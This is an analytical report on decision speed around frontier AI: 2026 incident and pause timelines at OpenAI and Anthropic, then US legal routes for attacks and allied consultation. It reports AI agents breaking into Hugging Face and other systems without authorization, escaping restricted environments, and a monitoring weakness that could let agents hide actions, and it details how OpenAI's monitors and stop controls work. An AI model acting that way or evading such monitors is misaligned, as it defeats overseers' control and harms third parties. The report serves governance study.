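In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence. The two companies have since loosened their partnership, and it is unclear whether that provision still applies. It was meant to settle when certain commercial terms between them would change, so even if it still applies, the panel would have no obvious role in approving an act against a third company.

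All these rules concern training, internal use and release. No leading company is known to have a procedure for deciding whether to use its AI against rivals. The lack of one could speed up such a decision, because no rule lists the people a chief executive must ask, or slow it down, because executives, directors and lawyers would first have to argue about who has the authority to decide.

### The dates

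The table covers the 2026 decisions with the best-documented dates, grouped into stopping work, starting or resuming it, and telling outsiders. Some intervals are measured from when a company recognized a problem, and others from when the harm began.

| Type | Decision or announcement | Counted from | Date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | OpenAI shuts down a training service | Tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, 20 July | 20 July | 0 |
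| Stop | OpenAI pauses Astra work that lacks new security controls | Finding that Astra might be Critical, 6 August | By 7 August | 1 or less |
| Stop | OpenAI pauses its most capable models | An agent's unauthorized internet access, 20 September | 20 September | 0 |
| Start | OpenAI resumes training | The September pause | 1 October | 11 |
| Start | OpenAI begins releasing Astra | Finding that Astra might be Critical, 6 August | 3 September | 28 |
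| Tell | OpenAI announces that Astra might be Critical | The same finding | 7 August | 1 |
| Tell | OpenAI admits its part in the Hugging Face attack | Start of the attack, 11 July | 21 July | 10 |
| Tell | OpenAI announces that training has resumed | Resumption, 1 October | 23 October | 22 |
| Tell | Australia's government learns that an AI agent entered one of its portals | The access, 18 June | 10 September | 84 |

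Anthropic also halted its external cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public admission. The timing suggests that one company's incident can prompt another to stop, though Anthropic may have had its own reasons.

### Stopping

OpenAI could stop quickly because it needed nobody else's agreement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company shut down the service on 20 July after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes an immediate pause on research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company later paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

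Recognizing the problem took much longer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. Another team had seen related signs about a month earlier. The shutdown came 23 days after the June alert, and nearly all of that time passed before OpenAI recognized the problem. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

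The last step, linking the attack to OpenAI's own agents, depended on information from the victim, Hugging Face. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it that day without knowing that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July OpenAI found that agents had broken into its internal systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI might have taken several more days to make the connection if Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack.

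In June, OpenAI's staff could let an evaluation continue because they were not convinced of the danger. OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof. Its monitoring system should now issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Management pre-authorized this pause in August for all later cases that meet the condition.

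A new control system also shortens the execution time. According to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a model in OpenAI's research systems now needs permission from a central service before it can produce output. Output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a task. If the service fails, every request waits until it works again. OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates the system's announcement to 9 November. The two 30-minute limits and the 35 seconds together allow about an hour between a monitor's first finding and a full stop.

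This only helps if the monitor detects the activity. On 22 October, the research groups METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not checked the repairs.

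Stopping is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and acknowledges long delays to its research. But a company that pauses by mistake can restart the next morning, so a tired engineer can reasonably order a pause at night on weak evidence.

### Releasing and resuming

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much more evidence a company wants before going ahead than before taking precautions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, draws on evaluations from "the past few days". Staff had concluded the night before that they "cannot rule out" the Critical level, which was enough for OpenAI to pause some work and tighten security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the firm classification on 1 September, 26 days after that conclusion. In further tests before then,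 Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

The two conclusions required different standards of proof. A company can pause on a suspicion, but a leader who wanted to use Astra against a rival would need to know that it worked. The 26 days are therefore the better guide to how long it might take to recognize a decisive capability before using it, though they may be an overestimate. OpenAI had little reason to hurry the classification because it had already adopted interim precautions and was working on safeguards at the same time. Its first finding shows that a few days of testing can produce a strong result. Recognition could take anything from a few days to about four weeks, depending on how certain the leader had to be.

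OpenAI released Astra two days after classifying it, but the decision took longer. When the company announced the classification, it had already judged the safeguards good enough for release, though it declined to give a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Most of the approval work came before the formal classification, just as it had come before the bombing order of July 1945. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. A partial release like this is easier to approve because the company can put off the hardest question, whether to release those capabilities widely.

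Training resumed sooner than that after the September incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's own count of 11 days. OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, and OpenAI had to repair these before it could restart training. The length of the pause therefore depended mainly on how many flaws the agents found. After the July incident, OpenAI had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, more than five weeks after the shutdown.

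New safety documentation will probably slow the next restart. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any large reinforcement learning run. A full safety case, the kind of argument that aviation and nuclear regulators expect, is still only a goal. The requirement delays only decisions to proceed, because a company can stop a run without writing a safety case.

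The press reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. On 18 November, 51 days later, OpenAI still named it as an example of a model it was holding back. Because the delay has no end date yet, an average of completed decisions would omit it, just as it would omit the strikes that governments never ordered.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He said it would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve security and alignment. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks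 is also close to the seven weeks that a model typically holds first place.

The delay is evidence that AI companies don't always put speed first. But Anthropic accepted a delay on a model that did not yet exist. A company would find it much harder to hold off using a decisive capability it already had while a rival was catching up.

In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) reports that the company has also set a fixed wait of 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. This rule is more relevant than most to a decisive capability, because a company could extend its lead by having each model help build the next. A two-week wait would use up more than a quarter of a seven-week lead.

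### Telling outsiders

OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical and told the public within a day. It also acted quickly on the Hugging Face breach once it understood what had happened. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI publicly admitted its models' role five days after Hugging Face's disclosure and one day after making the connection. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, gives a longer count. By OpenAI's own timeline, the two companies made the connection together on the ninth day, so the reports probably differ on whether that conversation counts as telling Hugging Face.

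The Australian case took 84 days, but the two known dates do not show when the company responsible discovered the access. Many of the year's incidents came to light only when companies searched their old records. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July and has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity. Some of the 84 days may therefore have passed before the company noticed the access, and it would be unfair to count them all as reluctance to report it.

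Reluctance probably still explains part of the difference between the cases. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, there was no victim, and the company could present the finding as a sign of responsibility. Admitting that its agents had broken into someone else's systems exposed it to investigation. Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena by late August. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued in November, when the state's attorney general described 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes external reporting in its procedure for critical safety incidents, but lawyers will want to review a report that could become evidence, which takes time.

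OpenAI took longer to disclose less urgent news. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. On 21 July it had mentioned strict new controls that would slow its research, but it did not describe the two-week training pause until 18 August. In both cases, rivals and governments relying on public statements learned weeks late whether OpenAI was training its most capable models.

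### How far the dates can be trusted

Most of these dates come from the companies, which choose what to publish. OpenAI disclosed the night it reached its conclusion about Astra but not the day Astra's evaluations began, so outsiders cannot measure the full recognition lag. It also disclosed how long the summer training pause lasted but not exactly when it started.

OpenAI asked two independent reviewers, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but leaves out the alert of 27 June and the days from 16 to 20 July, when OpenAI worked out what had happened. The omitted dates matter most for measuring how fast the company decided. OpenAI had reason to publish a flattering account, yet it disclosed that it had missed the alert, which makes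 the rest of its timeline somewhat more credible.

Outside scrutiny is growing slowly. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November, 65 days later. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the pledge. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

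Court cases may produce better records. Much of what outsiders know about the timing of the 2023 board crisis comes from sworn testimony, and the California lawsuit could lead to similar testimony about the summer of 2026. Such evidence tends to become public years after the events.

### Using these systems for an act against a rival

OpenAI designed its new safeguards for accidents, but they would also hinder a deliberate attack. The company now trains its most capable models without live internet access. Agentic tasks need an approved safety justification before the central service will let them run. A monitor that detected a model breaking into a competitor's computers should page three teams of employees, who would be expected to stop the model within half an hour.

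A chief executive who wanted to launch such an attack would therefore have to get the task exempted from these controls or have them rewritten. Either step would involve more engineers, any of whom could refuse. In July, by contrast, OpenAI's agents broke into another company although nobody had authorized it, and staff noticed too late to prevent it. The safeguards have since made a deliberate attack harder to start too.

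The delay these controls would add depends on who can grant exemptions. Management can already overrule the Safety Advisory Group. If a handful of senior people could also approve a safety justification and silence an alert, the controls might delay them by only a few hours. If an exemption needed the agreement of several teams, or of the board committee, the executive would have to persuade people whose job is to look for reasons to stop. OpenAI has not said publicly which arrangement it uses.

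## What authorization does United States law require before such an act?

Federal law forbids anyone to break into or damage another organization's computers without authority, so an OpenAI executive who got an attack on a rival exempted from the company's controls would still be committing a crime. The United States government has lawful ways to attack a foreign rival, whether openly with its armed forces, secretly through an intelligence agency, or through the military's own hackers.

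| Route | Who approves | Who must be told | Deadline | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open military force | The president, and on a literal reading Congress too | Leaders of both houses | 48 hours after forces go in; 60-day limit without Congress's approval | Up to 30 more days to withdraw safely |
| Covert action | The president, in writing | Both intelligence committees | Before the action starts | Eight or so leaders only, or notice afterwards |
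| Military cyber operation | The president or the secretary of defense, under classified rules | Defense committees, if the operation is sensitive | 48 hours after the operation | Standing authority to answer attacks by four named countries |

In practice, a president can use any of these routes without waiting for Congress to vote. How much time the rules add depends mostly on executive branch lawyers and officials.

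### Open military force

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over Richard Nixon's veto, so that Congress and the president would decide together whether the country fights. The resolution, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, lists three grounds for sending forces into hostilities: a declaration of war, a specific statute, or an emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces. A foreign AI project would provide none of these, so the resolution, read literally, would require Congress to vote before a president bombed a foreign data center.

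Presidents of both parties have claimed more freedom than that. The Office of Legal Counsel is a small Justice Department office whose advice the executive branch treats as binding. It holds that the president can act alone if an operation serves important national interests and its expected nature, scope and duration fall short of "war in the constitutional sense". Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* points out that neither Congress nor the courts have ever endorsed this test, though they haven't aggressively challenged it.

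The resolution's other duties hardly delay an order. The U.S. Code requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", but the president judges what is possible. The law also requires two written reports, but only after fighting starts. One must reach the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate within 48 hours after forces enter hostilities. The other, added by a December 2023 law, must reach several committees within 48 hours of any incident in which American forces take part in an attack.

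The president must then stop using the forces within 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation, extends the limit, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. The 60 days start when the first report arrives or is due, whichever is earlier, so the limit can come as late as 62 days after the forces go in. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. The limit matters in a long war but would not affect a raid on a few data centers, which would be over in hours.

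The resolution does not define "hostilities", and presidents have used this omission to avoid the 60-day limit. When American air operations over Libya passed 60 days in 2011, Barack Obama's administration argued that they did not count as hostilities because American forces faced little danger and were not in sustained fighting. Donald Trump's first administration made a similar argument about its support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen. In December 2018 the Senate voted to end that support. *The War Powers Resolution* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) records this as the first time the full Senate had passed such a measure under the law's expedited procedure. Congress sent Trump a similar resolution in 2019, and he vetoed it. The U.S. Code still lets Congress order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision against similar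 devices makes that power doubtful. Opponents of an operation therefore probably need two-thirds of both houses to end it.

A president who asked Congress for a vote would lose more time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed an authorization in three days, and George W. Bush signed it four days later. In 2002 he sent Congress a draft authorization for war with Iraq on 19 September and signed the final version 27 days later, on 16 October. On 31 August 2013, Obama asked for authority to strike Syria over its use of chemical weapons. Neither house held a final vote, and two weeks later the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove the weapons instead. A request to Congress could add one to four weeks or stop the operation, and the rival would learn of the plan from the public debate.

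### Covert action

A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must first make a finding, which is a determination that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. Under section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the finding must be in writing and list the agencies taking part, and it cannot authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute. A separate section bars agencies from spending money on the action until the finding exists.

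Under section 3093, if the president has to act at once and there is no time to write a finding, an official must record the decision as the president makes it. The president then has up to 48 hours to turn that record into a written finding. A finding cannot otherwise approve something that has already happened. Secondary accounts sometimes describe a 48-hour deadline for telling Congress about a covert action, but section 3093 contains no such deadline.

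The president must report the finding that authorizes a covert action in writing to the intelligence committees of both houses as soon as possible after approving it, and before the action begins. Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that this requirement also applies to cyber capabilities used in a covert action.

The president can limit or delay notice to Congress in two ways. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests, the president can limit the report to the "Gang of Eight": the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The other committee members must still receive a general description. The president can also give no advance notice, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The statute sets no number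 of days. Ronald Reagan signed a finding on arms sales to Iran in January 1986, and Congress learned of the sales only when the press revealed them in November. Congress tightened the law in 1991 but kept the phrase "in a timely fashion."

The president does not need the agreement of these members of Congress to begin, though they can object in private or try to deny money for later operations. Once a finding is drafted, the president could satisfy the law in an afternoon by signing it and having an aide brief eight members.

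### Military cyber operations

Section 3093 exempts "traditional" military activities from the rules on covert action. For years government lawyers disagreed about whether a secret cyberattack by the armed forces qualified. Congress mostly settled the question in 2018 by classifying clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities. Cyber Command, the military's hacking organization, can therefore attack a foreign network in secret without a presidential finding. The secretary of defense must notify the congressional defense committees of a sensitive operation within 48 hours after it takes place.

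The War Powers Resolution probably adds no requirement here. It applies when a president sends forces into hostilities or foreign territory, and an operator at a keyboard in Maryland is not obviously in either. The 2023 reporting rule covers any "attack" involving American forces, which might include a cyberattack, but that report also comes after the act.

The internal rules that presidents set by directive have mattered more than the statutes. Presidents don't have to publish these directives, and EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) argues that the secrecy has prevented productive public debate. Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), signed in October 2012, is known in detail only because Edward Snowden leaked it. It required the president's specific approval for any operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage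 or retaliation. Proposals went through a series of National Security Council committees, where the State Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies could object. The directive generally called for the consent of countries where effects would occur, except in emergencies and for operations the president approved.

The 2016 campaign against the Islamic State's online media showed how slow approval could be. Cyber Command set up a task force in May and launched Operation Glowing Symphony in November, deleting files and locking the group's members out of their accounts. Some of the servers were in countries outside the war zone, including allied ones. Ellen Nakashima reported in The Washington Post in 2017 that the State Department, the CIA and the FBI wanted to notify the host governments, while Pentagon officials argued that notice was not required. This dispute explains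 only part of the six months between May and November, which also included the work of getting into the accounts. The dispute was over diplomacy and policy, and no statute required the agencies to agree.

Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), whose text remains classified. According to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, the memorandum let the Pentagon and Cyber Command start operations without first getting White House approval. That month, Congress also gave the military standing authority to respond in cyberspace to an active campaign of attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, once the president or the secretary of defense determines that one is under way. This is a form of pre-authorization, but a country that built a powerful AI system would not meet the condition unless it was also attacking the United States.

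An operation in June 2019 suggests how much faster the process could become. After Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off an airstrike, and Cyber Command attacked Iranian military computers the same day. Operators had prepared the attack for weeks, so the process was faster than in 2016 because of preparation as well as new rules.

The rules may have changed since. Joe Biden's administration reviewed NSPM-13, and DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported that Trump's second administration also planned to re-examine it. The government has not published a replacement, so outsiders can't tell exactly who would have to approve an attack on a rival's AI systems today. An attack serious enough to settle a strategic contest would almost certainly go to the president for approval.

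### How fast the lawyers have worked

In August 2010 the CIA traced a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Officials developed options early in 2011, including an airstrike and a helicopter raid. Obama ordered the raid on 29 April, and it took place two days later under the CIA's authority. Officials had spent most of the eight months trying to establish who lived there, and analysts were still unsure when Obama gave the order.

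Four lawyers from the CIA, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council worked on the legal questions while the bin Laden raid was being planned. Charlie Savage reported in The New York Times in 2015 that they did their own research, exchanged drafts by courier and completed five secret memos shortly before the raid. The memos covered issues including entering Pakistan without its consent and delaying notice to Congress. The attorney general learned of the plan only the day before the raid. The lawyers finished before Obama decided, so their work added no visible delay, but the secrecy left them few colleagues who could catch a mistake.

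The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 has a better-documented legal timetable. *Inside the operation* (Liptak, Khurshudyan and colleagues) reports that a small CIA team began tracking him in August 2025 and that preparations for the raid started in mid-December. Officials explained the plan to the Office of Legal Counsel on 22 December. The next day the office signed a 22-page opinion, prepared for the National Security Council's legal adviser (AP, *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power*, 2026). The opinion concluded that the operation would not amount to war, so the president needed no vote of Congress (Pompilio, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, 2026).

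Trump approved the operation in the days before Christmas, at about the same time as the lawyers signed their opinion. He gave the final order at 10:46 p.m. on 2 January, ten days after they signed. Weather explains much of the delay, and an official also mentioned the American strike on Nigeria at Christmas. Fortune (2026) quotes Trump as saying, "We waited four days". Troops reached Maduro's compound at 1:01 a.m., two hours and 15 minutes after the order, according to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026).

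The legal work took longer than one day, because the office had already been advising on the wider campaign against drug cartels for months. An unofficial copy of the opinion, *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025), begins by adopting that earlier analysis. It also describes the office as giving its advice orally first and in writing later. The Justice Department's list of opinions, *Office of Legal Counsel*, confirms the opinion's date of 23 December and the release of a redacted version on 13 January.

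Writing the opinion quickly made it weaker. Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, argues that the lawyers mainly wanted to produce a plausible justification quickly for an operation the administration had already invested in. He finds that they supported key points almost entirely with their office's earlier opinions, and sees no sign that specialists in the law of armed conflict reviewed the result. Just Security's analysis adds that the lawyers never decided the main question, whether the operation fell short of war. They listed several facts suggesting that it did not, then concluded that the president "likely could" find that it did. Lawyers can finish an opinion in a day if they leave the hardest judgment to their client.

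A first attack with a decisive AI capability would have fewer precedents. Lawyers might need longer to learn what the system does and how far its effects could spread, particularly if its developers disagreed about that. But if the Maduro opinion is a guide, lawyers could rely on older opinions about airstrikes and raids to give a determined White House an answer soon after it asked.

### What a company may do alone

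A company has no equivalent of a presidential finding. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization or to damage one deliberately, and it covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications. A first offense of intentional damage can bring up to ten years in prison. The act exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence work by government agencies, but has no exception for self-defense. A 2017 bill that never passed would have let victims of hacking pursue intruders into other networks, but not destroy other people's data.

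Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) describes a memorandum that Trump signed on 12 August 2026. The memorandum lets vetted American contractors, under federal control, carry out cyberattacks on foreign criminal organizations. Each operation needs written approval from two directors, one chosen by the attorney general and the other by the secretary of homeland security. Mayer Brown notes that the companies must act only on the government's behalf. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, a law firm's guide, likewise concludes that the memorandum does not seem to authorize companies to retaliate on their own.

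An AI company could not use this program against a competitor, because a rival laboratory is not a criminal organization. *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the program excludes even hackers directed by foreign states. *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that the directors cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to count as a use of force under international law. Destroying the hardware in a rival's data centers could well fall under that prohibition.

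The company could lawfully secure its own models, publish evidence of the danger or take its findings to the government. If officials wanted to use its system, they could sign a contract with the company and then follow one of the three government routes. For a covert action, the finding would have to disclose any plan to use an outside party that was neither part of the government nor its contractor. The company's lawful decision latency would therefore include both its own and the government's. A chief executive who expected the attack to put the company beyond the reach of any court might ignore the law, if the engineers were willing to ignore it too.

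### Delay and the choice of options

Past cases suggest that legal review adds zero to about three days when the target is foreign, the plan is finished and the president is willing. The lawyers were ready before the bin Laden order and took about a day to review the Maduro operation, and the White House counsel's advice on Iran in February 2026 did not delay that order. But all these operations went ahead, so the estimate leaves out any plan that lawyers or skeptical agencies persuaded officials to drop.

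In 2011, Eric Schmitt and Thom Shanker reported in The New York Times that American officials had considered opening the air campaign in Libya with a cyberattack on the country's air defenses. The officials could not settle whether the president could order it without informing Congress, and they also worried about setting a precedent and having too little time. The legal doubt did not delay the campaign, but it contributed to the decision to use aircraft and missiles instead.

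The form of the Maduro operation also fit its legal justification. FBI agents flew in with the soldiers, and the opinion described the military as supporting an arrest. In a passage that Just Security quotes, the lawyers doubted that their evidence would justify a lethal strike on Maduro himself outside the law of armed conflict. Officials may have wanted a trial anyway, so it is hard to know how much the lawyers changed the operation.

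Officials planning to stop a foreign AI project would have a legal reason to propose a secret military cyber operation, because it requires neither a finding nor advance notice to Congress. They would also have reason to prefer disabling software to destroying buildings, and one short attack to a campaign. The rules could lead them to choose the option that the fewest outsiders could question. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) includes war powers among the areas where the United States could show rivals that it would hold back.

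An act meant to stop every rival would have to stop American companies too, and none of these routes was designed for that. The law defines covert action as influencing conditions abroad, and the War Powers Resolution gives the president no power over American companies. The government would need court orders, export controls, emergency economic powers or the companies' cooperation. It can impose restrictions abruptly, as it did on Anthropic in June 2026, but companies can challenge them in court. A president might approve the foreign part of the act in days, but the government might then spend weeks in court over the domestic part while the American rivals kept working.

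## How much time does consulting allies add?

The statutes that govern an American attack do not require the president to consult other governments, but the president may have promised an ally a say or may need something the ally controls. Asking an ally to consent or take part can add months to a leader's decision. Telling it nothing, or notifying it without waiting for a reply, adds almost no time.

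| Practice | Case | Time taken | Delay to the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Britain agrees to the use of the atomic bomb, 1945 | 65 days | None |
| Participation | NATO prepares its first orders for air strikes over Kosovo, 1998 | 123 days | Unclear, because diplomacy continued |
| Participation | NATO orders the bombing after talks fail, 1999 | 4 days | Up to 4 days |
| Participation | Israel asks the United States to bomb Syria's reactor, 2007 | 86 days | Up to 86 days |
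| Participation | Britain decides whether to join strikes on Syria, 2013 | 8 days | The strikes never came |
| Notice | Israel tells Germany about the attack on Iran, 2026 | Hours | None |
| Silence | Israel tells Washington nothing about the Osirak raid, 1981 | None | None |

### British consent to the atomic bomb

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943 to combine their countries' work on the atomic bomb. In its first two clauses, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. The second promise gave Britain a formal veto over the bombing of Hiroshima.

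On 30 April 1945, London received a message from Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative in Washington. Wilson reported that the Americans intended to drop an atomic bomb in August, and asked whether Britain agreed. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Britain's atomic project, took the matter to Churchill on 2 May. According to *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009), Churchill sent a short reply 19 days later. Anderson drafted instructions for Wilson the same day, and Churchill took another 28 days to approve them. On 28 June, Wilson asked for a final answer in time for a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee, the joint body that oversaw the project. Churchill initialed his approval three days later. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that Wilson gave the committee Britain's consent on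 4 July.

The exchange took 65 days, 47 of them spent waiting for Churchill. It caused no delay, because Britain consented 12 days before the Trinity test and 21 days before the bombing order. If the request had reached London on the day of the test and Churchill had been equally slow, his answer would have come on 19 September, five weeks after Japan's surrender. He would probably have answered faster, since he took only three days once Wilson had a meeting to attend.

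In *The British Part in the Decision*, Britain's official war historian, Ehrman (1956), calls Britain's consent to using the bomb a "blank cheque". The British gave it without seeing the Interim Committee's recommendations or, apparently, hearing the arguments for using the bomb. Churchill had told Anderson that he would rather not insist on a "legalistic interpretation" of the agreement. Ehrman thinks this reflected the balance of power. The Pacific was an American theater, and the British had found that they got more out of the atomic partnership when they accepted a junior role.

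Hymans agrees that Britain could hardly have vetoed an attack the Americans were determined to make, but he says that Anderson, Lord Cherwell (the science adviser) and Lord Halifax (the ambassador in Washington) all had doubts about using the bomb without diplomatic preparation. Halifax went to Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Churchill kept most of his ministers and all his military chiefs too poorly informed to object. By Hymans's account, Churchill did not grasp the bomb's importance until he received the full report of the test on 22 July, 18 days after Britain had consented.

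Churchill could approve the bombing by initialing a page, but a serious consultation would have taken much longer. In March 1944 Anderson told him that the world would soon have to choose between international control of atomic weapons and an arms race with the Soviet Union. Anderson asked for a study of international control and for permission to brief the War Cabinet. When Churchill refused, Anderson and his colleagues arranged for the physicist Niels Bohr to put the case to Churchill and then to Roosevelt. The two leaders rejected the idea that September, so six months of lobbying by some of the best-informed men in Britain had not produced even a study.

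Britain kept its veto under the Quebec Agreement only until January 1948. US State Department records of postwar talks describe a document that would completely replace the agreement.

### NATO and Kosovo

NATO members consult, without voting, until they reach a decision that all of them can accept. NATO (2023) describes this as generally quick because members already know one another's positions. Any member can therefore block a decision, but a government can also let one pass without approving of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*, consensus means only that no government states an objection. In 1999, Greece was uncomfortable with a war against Serbia but chose not to object because it knew that its allies wanted to act.

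NATO's "silence procedure" makes it easier for governments to go along with a proposal. Officials circulate the proposal with a deadline, and the alliance adopts it unless a government objects in time. *To Protect the Pledge* argues that this helps governments save face, since none has to cast a vote. The deadline also stops a government from delaying a decision by not answering. An objection reopens the discussion, although the other members may find a way around it. In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, France, Belgium and Germany blocked plans to help defend Turkey. Six days later the allies approved the plans in a committee that France did not belong to.

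In 1998, government forces were fighting ethnic Albanian separatists in Kosovo, a province of Serbia within Yugoslavia. NATO's defense ministers asked for military options on 12 June, according to a NATO fact sheet. On 13 October, 123 days later, the alliance issued activation orders for air strikes, which it expected to begin in about 96 hours (NATO 1998). The strikes began on 24 March 1999, 162 days after the orders.

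Consultation explains little of this second interval, because the allies spent most of the 162 days deliberately waiting or trying to avoid the war. They had issued the October orders to pressure the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, and the American envoy Richard Holbrooke soon secured an agreement with him. The fighting paused briefly. The Congressional Research Service's *Kosovo Conflict Chronology* describes how a massacre of Albanian civilians at Racak in January 1999 renewed international attention to the conflict and to efforts to negotiate a settlement.

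The members shortened the last stage by delegating it. On 30 January they agreed that the secretary general, Javier Solana, could authorize air strikes if Yugoslavia did not meet their demands (NATO, 1999). This was a form of pre-authorization, although Solana still had to consult them. Talks on a settlement broke down on 19 March. According to NATO (1999), Solana consulted all nineteen allies, received authority for a wider range of operations on 22 March, and announced the order the next day, four days after the talks failed.

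It is harder to tell how much of the earlier 123 days was due to consultation. Military staffs had to draw up plans, and several governments doubted that NATO could lawfully attack without a resolution from the United Nations Security Council. An alliance that had not prepared for a particular conflict might take about as long to settle such doubts.

The allies also kept a say over targets after the bombing began. American, British and French leaders reviewed the most sensitive ones, and President Jacques Chirac later claimed that Belgrade's bridges were still standing because of French objections. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air campaign, complained to the Senate that October about limits on what he could attack. The United States avoided some of the difficulty by planning its stealth missions separately. The campaign lasted 78 days, far longer than many officials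 had expected, though bad weather and Milošević's refusal to yield also prolonged it. An AI attack that took minutes would need the allies' approval only once, but a long campaign against rivals who kept rebuilding could need it repeatedly.

### Syria, 2013

On 21 August 2013, a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Barack Obama prepared to punish the Syrian government with missile strikes, and Britain and France expected to join. The British prime minister, David Cameron, recalled Parliament from its summer break and on 29 August asked it to support military action in principle. He lost by 285 votes to 272 and said Britain would stay out.

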